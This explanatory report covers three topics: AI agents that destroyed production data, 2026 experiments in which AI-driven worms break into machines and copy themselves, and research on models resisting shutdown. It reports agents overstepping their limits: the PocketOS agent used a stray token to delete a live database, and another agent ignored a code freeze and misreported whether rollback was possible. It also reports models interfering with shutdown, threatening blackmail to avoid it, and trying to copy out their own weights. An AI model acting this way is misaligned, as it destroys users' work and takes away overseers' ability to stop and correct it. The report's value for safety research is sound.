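- The report of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".

Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

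Amazon's statements about the second event are hard to reconcile. Employees told the newspaper that an older tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first answered that "both instances" were user error and that the one involving Q Developer had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later denied that a second event had "impacted AWS", which is consistent with its first answer only if that phrase means that customers noticed.

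The incident was small, as Amazon says, and far smaller than the AWS outage two months earlier. But Amazon did not describe in its reply what Kiro did, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper explains what problem the engineers wanted to fix or why the repair took so long.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Both sides of the PocketOS case published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote while the data was still missing. Railway, the company that hosted the data, replied after recovering it, through Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on most of the sequence:

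1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into login details that did not match.
2. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It searched for a *token*, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account.
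4. It sent Railway a single request with the token. Railway deleted the volume immediately, and the volume held the live data.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The backups Crane could see disappeared along with the volume, and his newest other copy was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, though it eventually recovered all of it.

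Crane says that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. His list of narrower tokens supports part of Crane's complaint, because most of them limit which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have protected the live data, but one for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete its database.

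### Would a script have done the same?

One way to test Amazon's argument is to replace the agent with a fixed script (a list of commands written in advance) that has the same permissions.

At PocketOS, a script would normally have reported an error and quit at the failed login, unless its author had told it what to do next. The agent looked for another way in. It searched the files, used a token meant for something else and deleted the volume, though nobody had specified any of these steps. Only the last step would have been the same with a script, because Railway was carrying out a valid request.

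A script containing the same command could have wiped Lemkin's database, and done just as much harm because the database was shared. But the script's author would have chosen the command beforehand, and Lemkin could have enforced his freeze by not running the script. The agent chose the command during the freeze. It also made up an answer about rollback, which no ordinary script would have done. Ordinary software can still mislead people about what they have lost, as when Railway's dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable although they still existed.

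A script with a "delete and recreate" step would have done the same damage if it had run under the same role as Kiro. Engineers often rebuild a faulty cloud environment from a template, and on a test system this can be the quickest repair. But if the Financial Times is right, Kiro chose that step itself. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that in this case Kiro made it.

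Amazon has therefore shown that correct permissions would have prevented the outage, but not that the AI's involvement was a coincidence. The deletion required both a role that allowed it and a decision to delete, so "user error" and "AI error" can both describe the same event. Knight Capital's losses likewise required both old code and a missed server.

Amazon's claim about what could happen also leaves out how often it happens. Suppose an engineer makes 20 changes a day, an agent makes 200, and each change has the same one-in-100,000 chance of destroying something important. The engineer would cause such an accident about once every 14 years, and the agent about once every 16 months. Giving an agent excessive permissions can therefore be more dangerous than giving them to a person, even if each change the agent makes is no riskier.

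No one knows how often AI agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells products to protect against this risk, and calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that went well.

AI can also contribute to an outage without changing the system itself. Amazon said that one of its shopping site's failures in March 2026 involved AI, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) links some outages in November 2026 to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found.

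### Least privilege, separation and approval

Three standard safeguards apply to all of these cases. *Least privilege* gives each person or program only the access needed for its task. Separating test and live systems keeps experiments away from real data. Approval requires a person to confirm a destructive action before it happens.

| | Least privilege | Separate test and live systems | Approval for deletions |
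|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit** | Would have worked if the agent could only read live data | Would have worked | Would have worked if it covered "db:push" |
| **Kiro** | Would have worked, by Amazon's own account | Little help if the task was to repair the live service | Would probably have worked with a second reviewer |
| **PocketOS** | Would have worked with a token limited to staging | Existed, but the token reached both | Would have worked at Railway's end |

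Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because an agent can use any password it finds, not just those it was given. The PocketOS agent therefore had the permissions of every token it could read on the machine, whatever Crane had intended. Anyone who gives an agent its user's full permissions, as AWS employees described, also assumes that it will share the user's sense of which systems matter. Abdelwahab argues that agents often lack this sense. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the PocketOS agent's mistake about staging fits his argument.

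Written rules limit an agent less reliably than permissions do. The PocketOS agent broke an instruction not to guess. Crane says it also broke a rule against irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Read literally, though, that rule did not cover a request to a hosting company. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the services an agent uses must enforce the limits.

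Requiring a user to approve an agent's commands works only if the user pays attention. Checking 200 commands a day for ten seconds each would take about 33 minutes. Anthropic's agent Claude Code lets users decide when it must ask for approval, but some programmers loosen the settings to save time, according to Fortune (2026).

Even an attentive user can approve a destructive command by mistake. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on the newsletter alexeyondata, describes how Alexey Grigorev lost the live systems of his teaching site, DataTalks.Club. Claude Code said it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in a description of a cloud system. Grigorev didn't stop it because he thought the list covered only some new duplicates. It also covered the live site, because he had chosen to run two sites on shared equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had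 advised him against sharing it.

Asking the user to approve only deletions would take less time, but the software would have to recognise them. On Crane's computer, the command that did the damage was a web request like many others. Railway's server could identify it as a deletion, so it was a better place for a check. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through the dashboard, and after the incident it extended this to deletions requested by programs and to backups. A delay like this works even when neither the agent nor its user realises at the time that anything is wrong.

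### Stopping the agent and recovering the data

Nothing in the accounts of these incidents suggests that an agent tried to keep running or to prevent a repair. Lemkin and Crane both questioned their agents after the damage and could have closed the program at any time. But being able to stop an agent was little help when a deletion took seconds. At AWS, stopping Kiro between the deletion and the rebuilding might even have prolonged the outage.

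In each case, recovery depended on a provider's copy that the customer had not known about or had believed lost. Replit had kept earlier versions of the database, and Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Grigorev's snapshots were lost with his database, but Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day, according to a report quoted on the forum Lemmy.

In October 2026, an AI agent with access to a Swedish television production's server deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, according to a newspaper account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had also failed, and the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI.

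## Experiments with self-copying AI programs, 2026

In 2026, researchers built programs that used an AI model to work out their own attacks, whereas the Conficker worm changed only when its makers wrote a new version. In laboratory tests, the AI programs broke into computers and copied themselves from one to the next without a person directing them. The computers were easy targets that nobody was defending, and security experts disagree about how well the results apply to real networks.

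An AI program needs more than Conficker did to copy itself. Its largest part is the model's *weights*, a file of numbers produced by training, which can exceed 100 gigabytes. It also needs a *harness*, the ordinary software that turns the model's decisions into actions, and a computer with a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough to run the model.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm driven by an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model dated from 2025 and fitted on a single GPU. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual servers, workstations and smart devices to resemble a company's network, and planted at least one known kind of weakness on each. They released the worm from one machine, let it run for seven days, and repeated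 the trial 15 times.

On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 of the 33 machines (70 percent) and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper gives the share of the network broken into as 73.8 percent, but that figure is the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found, not by all 33 machines.

Only 44 percent of attempts to break in succeeded. In most failures, the model chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this because each copy could retry machines that other copies had failed to break into. If every machine had been equally hard, five attempts at each would have compromised about 94 percent of them, so some machines were probably much harder than average.

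The copies also shared stolen passwords and reserved targets so that no two copies attacked the same machine at once. The Morris worm's copies, by contrast, coordinated so badly that they crashed their host machines.

On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code after an attack failed. The researchers therefore could not trust its logs, and checked the infected machines directly to find out what it had done. Because the worm could also have changed a safeguard inside the virtual machines, they put every containment measure on the physical computers that hosted the network, which it could not access.

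The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities published in April and May 2026, after its model was trained, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. The harness gave the model public information about these flaws during the trial, so the worm did not discover them itself. For two of the three, a single document with published instructions was enough.

### Patching and the missing off switch

Guan and colleagues argue that their worm differs from older ones in two ways. A worm such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it exploited stopped it from spreading. Their worm devises an attack for each machine, so patching one flaw blocks only the attacks that rely on it. It also runs on hijacked hardware with a model that anyone can download, so no AI company can end the outbreak by closing an account or refusing requests.

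Some older malware could spread in ways that no patch could prevent. The Morris worm guessed passwords. Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million systems when police took it down in 2021, needed no software flaw, as Marcus Hutchins recounts on MalwareTech. It spread by replying to messages in its victims' inboxes. The AI worm differs from these in that it can vary its methods without help from its makers.

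Fast patching matters more against a worm that can use newly published vulnerabilities. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, puts the time between a vulnerability's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack at three hours, down from ten months five years earlier. Organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch.

Like the earlier worm Conficker C, this one has no central point to shut off, so defenders lose a method that works against people who misuse commercial AI services. Guan and colleagues also say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the remaining copies would share out the work and could reinfect cleaned machines. This claim seems too strong. Copies on machines without a GPU cannot run the model and have to send their queries to a machine that has one. The test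 network had five designated GPU hosts. If defenders isolated every machine running the model, the other copies would have nothing to direct them.

The worm's ability to adapt also has limits. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve, because natural selection needs differences between parent and offspring. The hundredth copy of such a worm has the same model as the first, so it is no better at writing code. Hintze also had a small model train its successor on the parent's output, but this took days of GPU time and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. A worm that edits its harness might still accumulate useful or harmful changes there.

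### Copying the model itself

In Guan and colleagues' main trials, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs, which let the researchers run several networks at once. The worm did not have to install its model on each new GPU machine. In a separate test, it successfully installed the model in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had studied this step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an AI agent to break into a server through a flawed web application, find login details, and install a complete copy of a model and its harness on the server. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

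| Model directing the attack | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
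| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Claude and GPT results show how well a stronger model can install a copy, but not that either can escape from the company that runs it.

In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada with a single written instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The researchers stopped the chain after it reached India, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

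The number of copies of a worm grows as long as each copy produces more than one other on average, even if most attempts fail. At a success rate of 33 percent, three attempts in a row would all succeed only about once in 27 tries, but the worm would still spread if each copy attacked more than three suitable machines. At 6 percent, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's rate against its third target, each copy would have to attack more than 16. Finding that many suitable machines might be harder than breaking into them.

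### Released by people, or on a model's own initiative

Air and colleagues distinguish the danger that a person releases a self-copying agent on purpose from the danger that an agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. Every agent in their experiment was instructed to copy itself, so the experiment measured only whether models can do so. People also built Guan and colleagues' worm and chose its goal.

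Deliberate release is much closer to what the experiments showed. The models that copied themselves are publicly available, and hardware for the smaller ones cost $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Refusals offer little protection because an attacker can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model to comply, so leaving refusals out of the success rate is reasonable for this danger.

A model acting on its own initiative would first need some tendency to copy itself. A leading commercial model would also have to steal or recreate its own weights and find enough hardware to run them. Air and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which success at replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. No model in those tests tried to replicate spontaneously. Models did make attempts in other experiments, but in contrived circumstances. In one, researchers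 trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.

The owner of an infected computer faces the same problem in both cases. The person who released the worm might be no more able to help, as Morris found.

### Hutchins's objection

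Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry's encryption in 2017, argued in September 2026 that security companies were exaggerating the threat from AI attacks. He writes that autonomous attacks are decades old and that the older ones were far faster. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Healey, who worked on security at an investment bank at the time, recalls that the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it installed the patch.

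Hutchins is right that self-copying AI programs spread more slowly than WannaCry, which he says could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so growing from one machine to a thousand would take at least five hours even if every attempt succeeded. Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target.

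A slow worm gives defenders more time, but many would not use it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, twice as long as the AI worm took to reach half the network. Hutchins says that security staff often raise the alarm in time, but their organisations then take days to act.

The novelty that Guan and colleagues claim also has little to do with speed. Slammer depended on a single flaw, so a patched computer was permanently safe from it. An AI worm that finds one route closed can look for another, even if the search is slow. The long history of autonomous attacks doesn't refute their claim either, because it shows that worms can spread without human help but not that they can devise new methods without it.

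Hutchins also argues that most company networks are so alike that a simple script could take an attacker from the first infected computer to control of the whole network. If so, a worm that can reason has little advantage over a scripted one. Guan and colleagues' results count somewhat against this. Their worm identified weaknesses that look different on every machine, such as a badly configured website, about as often as it identified flaws from a public catalogue (83 and 80 percent). But it was noticeably worse at breaking into Windows machines and websites than at attacking familiar Linux services. Running a scripted worm on the same 33 machines would help show how much the model contributed.

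He also doubts that criminals need AI. They can already buy malware and stolen access and hire programmers, and they succeed often enough without automating the rest. As an example of what AI attacks cost, he cites a UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than the one in the worm. The model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and he estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000. A worm running on stolen GPUs would avoid most of that cost after its release, but somebody would still have to build it.

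This is a good reason to expect slow adoption by people who attack for profit. It applies less to governments, or to people who release a worm out of curiosity. Morris didn't stand to gain any money, and Healey notes that amateurs seeking amusement or bragging rights carried out many of the early internet's attacks. He cites an estimate that the worms of 1999 to 2004 cost more than $250 billion in today's money.

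The two sides recommend similar defences. Guan and colleagues want companies to divide their networks so that an infected machine can reach few others, and to check every request for access. Hutchins also recommends giving each machine a different administrator password and automatically isolating any computer on which someone appears to be stealing passwords. He thinks companies should do this even if AI attacks never become common.

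### Easy targets and scarce processors

The test networks had almost none of these defences. Guan and colleagues ran no antivirus, intrusion detection or active firewalls. Every machine had a weakness and could reach all the others. They left out features for hiding the worm, and its unusual network traffic and repeated use of the same passwords made it detectable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the study as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly, and says that dividing networks, cancelling stolen passwords and patching would still block the worm's routes.

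The researchers also gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model made so many mistakes when installing software. The model took over only when these tools failed. With the tools, the worm installed a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had broken into.

The Palisade targets were simpler still. Each web application had one easy flaw and gave access to the server's login details, which real applications rarely do. The agent's instructions also included the target's address. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

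Hardware may be the tightest limit on self-copying for now. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with a suitable GPU. Copying the larger Qwen model also requires sending about 119 gigabytes over the network. For similar reasons, Hintze thinks the secret spread of a large current model would be easy to detect. But transfers of that size are routine at a company that works with AI.

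Uuk and colleagues called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting in October 2026. They based this on two 2025 studies that disagreed, and neither study showed an AI repeatedly copying itself past realistic obstacles. The 2026 experiments did show repeated break-ins, but they did not test whether an AI could avoid detection or survive an organised attempt to remove it.

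### From data centres to television boxes

If smaller models could do the same work, a worm would not need data-centre GPUs. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this idea at Anthropic in October (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). They connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a medium-sized model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. According to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, setting up the software for one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours at that speed.

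In a separate test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to spread an AI model across eight simulated Android devices, and reached all eight in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 ran on an outside server, and the model it installed was much smaller (林, 2026, *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*). The three smaller models that tried to direct the process did not get any device working. Nobody had yet shown a model capable enough to direct the spread and small enough to run on the devices it infected.

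Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The projection uses a general index of AI ability, which is only a rough guide to success at this task. They expect copies of such a worm might take days to double in number. The worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point of control and could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. In their tests, one small model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware.

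The simulated devices had a debugging connection that required no password, so the test left out much of the difficulty of breaking in. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Anthropic's researchers therefore call the results an upper bound, and quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But some real television boxes also leave the factory with this connection open, and Kimwolf, a botnet that the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed in August 2026, infects them.

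Kimwolf is conventional malware. Attackers outside the laboratory have used AI too, but in the best-known cases the AI did not copy itself. Guan and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made a handful of key decisions. Healey mentions a later ransomware infection in which an AI ran the whole extortion operation. Arntz (2026) reports in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat now than AI systems acting on their own.

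## Experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down

The self-copying programs of 2026 spread because people had told them to. Other researchers have studied *shutdown resistance*, in which an AI model interferes with its own shutdown without being told to, or even after being told not to. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some leading models did this often in a small laboratory test. But the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, and researchers at Google DeepMind reduced it to zero. In tests from October 2026, the best commercial models almost always stopped when they could check who was asking, but some did much worse when they couldn't.

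### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives*, before today's models existed, that most systems with goals will try to protect themselves, even if nobody designs them to. The text of his talk, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

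Suppose a system gets a value of 1 for finishing its task and 0 for not finishing. With probability *p*, someone shuts it down first. It can prevent the shutdown at a cost of *c*, in effort or risk:

value of leaving the switch alone = 1 − *p*

value of preventing shutdown = 1 − *c*

Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for finishing its task. Preventing shutdown raises its expected reward whenever *c*, the reward lost by interfering, is less than *p*, the chance of shutdown. If *p* is 20 percent and *c* is 0.05, the expected reward is 0.95 if the system interferes and 0.80 if it leaves the switch alone. A more capable system probably has a lower *c*. Once the task is finished, shutdown no longer reduces the reward, so the system gains nothing by preventing it.

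This leaves out everything else the system might value. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival can help one of them while harming the rest. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. If the system loses a further *k* by ignoring a request, it gains from preventing shutdown only when *c* + *k* is less than *p*. Omohundro allowed for something like this in a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), which describes the drives as tendencies that systems act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

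### Indifference and uncertainty

One way to remove the incentive to prevent shutdown is to make shutdown worth as much to the system as finishing. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1 whatever happens, so the system has no reason to prevent shutdown if doing so has even a slight downside. But the two values must match exactly. If shutdown is worth slightly less than finishing, the system again has a reason to prevent it, and if it is worth more, the system has a reason to get itself switched off. Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this, which Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to stop will press it. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural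 replies reject this assumption.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building systems whose goal is to be switched off. The standard objection is that such systems might manipulate people into switching them off. Goldstein considers this less serious than critics do.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes another assumption in the example above, that a shutdown happens with some probability and gives the system no information. In the game, a robot tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, so her decision to switch it off is evidence that its plan was bad. The robot can bypass her and act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off.

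Say the robot thinks its plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 to her and a 10 percent chance of being worth −5:

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 if she always judges correctly, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

The robot gains 0.5 by letting her keep control of the switch, but only because it is uncertain whether the plan is good. If it were certain that the plan was good, waiting would gain nothing, and any chance that she would make a mistake would make disabling the switch the better choice. If she decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.4*e*, which is better than acting at once only while *e* is below about 36 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the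 toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error.

Companies don't build language models around an explicit score like this, so the theory is a reason to look for shutdown resistance but not a way to predict how often it will occur.

### Palisade's maths problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer they operated by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer was about to shut down. A model could let that happen and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

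The researchers then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered with the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

In the worked example's terms, *p* was close to 1 and *c* was small, so a system whose only goal was to solve the maths problems would have interfered in every run. Something must have stopped the models that never interfered, most likely their training to behave as people want.

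Small changes in wording had large and sometimes odd effects:

- OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 47 percent of tests even when the instruction added "even if you have not completed the task".
- Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where an app's developer gives a model its standing orders, made interference more frequent. OpenAI trains its models to rank those orders above a user's, so the opposite should have happened.
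- Asking models to allow "the machine" to be shut down, instead of "yourself", reduced interference by o3 but not by the others.
- A warning that the model would "never run again" increased interference substantially in every model that Palisade tested with it.

### Google DeepMind's reply

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which order came first. The user had asked them to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that made this impossible. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs for each version:

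| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance mention, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

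The clearer instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting in 500 runs.

The 7 percent figure makes the result look worse than it was, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. In many of the other runs, Gemini tried to hand in its answers early or save them. It sometimes stopped typing commands because it took that to be how to accept a shutdown. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. In its clearest version, Google DeepMind changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

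BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week outside replication, supports both groups. Despite an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in Palisade's experiment. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini's resistance fell to zero. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 with up to 0.3 percent. A company that stops its agents a million times a year would have 3,000 failures at a rate of 0.3 percent.

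Palisade later tested clearer instructions in a study of thirteen models, which Thorstad summarises. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, initially resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Asking them to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told that shutdown came before the task, but in only 2 percent when told that shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own setting and found them less effective than the ones it had written.

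Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, on one harmless task. That is a fair reading of the rates after the instructions were clarified. But an operator has to know in advance that the instructions need clarifying, and Palisade responds, in a quote from Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions". Google DeepMind largely agrees, and treats the behaviour as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than as evidence that a model is pursuing its own agenda.

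### Finishing the task or staying alive

Google DeepMind's last test fits the worked example well. Once the model had submitted its answers, it lost nothing by being shut down, and it complied every time. This is evidence against the model having a wish to survive, but not against Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot resists shutdown because its goal is to win at chess.

Two commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about how much the results show. One held that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful, and that explicit instructions had merely outweighed this. He expected the same reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. The other, apparently one of the investigators, thought all the results were explained by models seeing that shutdown would stop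 their current task, rather than by a general habit of self-preservation learned in training. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict that a model will resist shutdown during a task but obey a clear order.

A reader of Palisade's report suspected that the models were acting as if a hidden examiner would grade their work, as happens in training, so he rewrote the task to award points for a shutdown. Interference fell to 0 or 1 in 100 runs for each OpenAI model he tested. It stayed at 2 or lower when he added a line similar to Palisade's about never running again, which had raised the rate in Palisade's own tests. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* likewise describes models that "go hard" at tasks.

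Other experiments are harder to explain by an unfinished task. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. University of California researchers found that models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew other models were present, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human concern for others from their training data. Anthropic similarly attributes its result to internet text and fiction that portray AI as deceptive and bent on survival, The Jerusalem Post reports. If so, the models may be imitating what they were trained on, but a model that imitates a threatened AI could still disable a real shutdown switch.

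These experiments don't establish that models have a lasting aim to survive. Such an aim should show up across unrelated situations, including those with no task left to finish and those where survival makes the task go worse. Most tests put a model in one invented scene for a few minutes, and the models' responses often mention that it might be a test. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini's responses raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply. With an advance warning, there were fewer failures, but 89 percent of them included this suggestion. Palisade says that research of this kind mostly shows that a model *can* behave in a certain way, and reveals less about when and why it does.

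### Tests of newer models

In 2026 Palisade Research extended the experiment to a physical robot. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol, with a large red button that would shut the robot down. After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced the simulated rate but not to zero. Ten physical trials are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they show that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems.

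*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. The researchers took records of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what each of seven models did next. The requests included a plain order, a report of a production emergency and a warning about costs. In the main tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests across two collections of benchmark tasks and one of real conversations between programmers and AI agents.

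GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each failed to stop in no more than 0.3 percent of tests in any collection. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B failed most often, in 11.7 percent of tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers also ran a smaller set of Terminal-Bench tests without a signature check. In a third set, they hid a false shutdown request in files or query results that the agent would read, and the correct response was to keep working.

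| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

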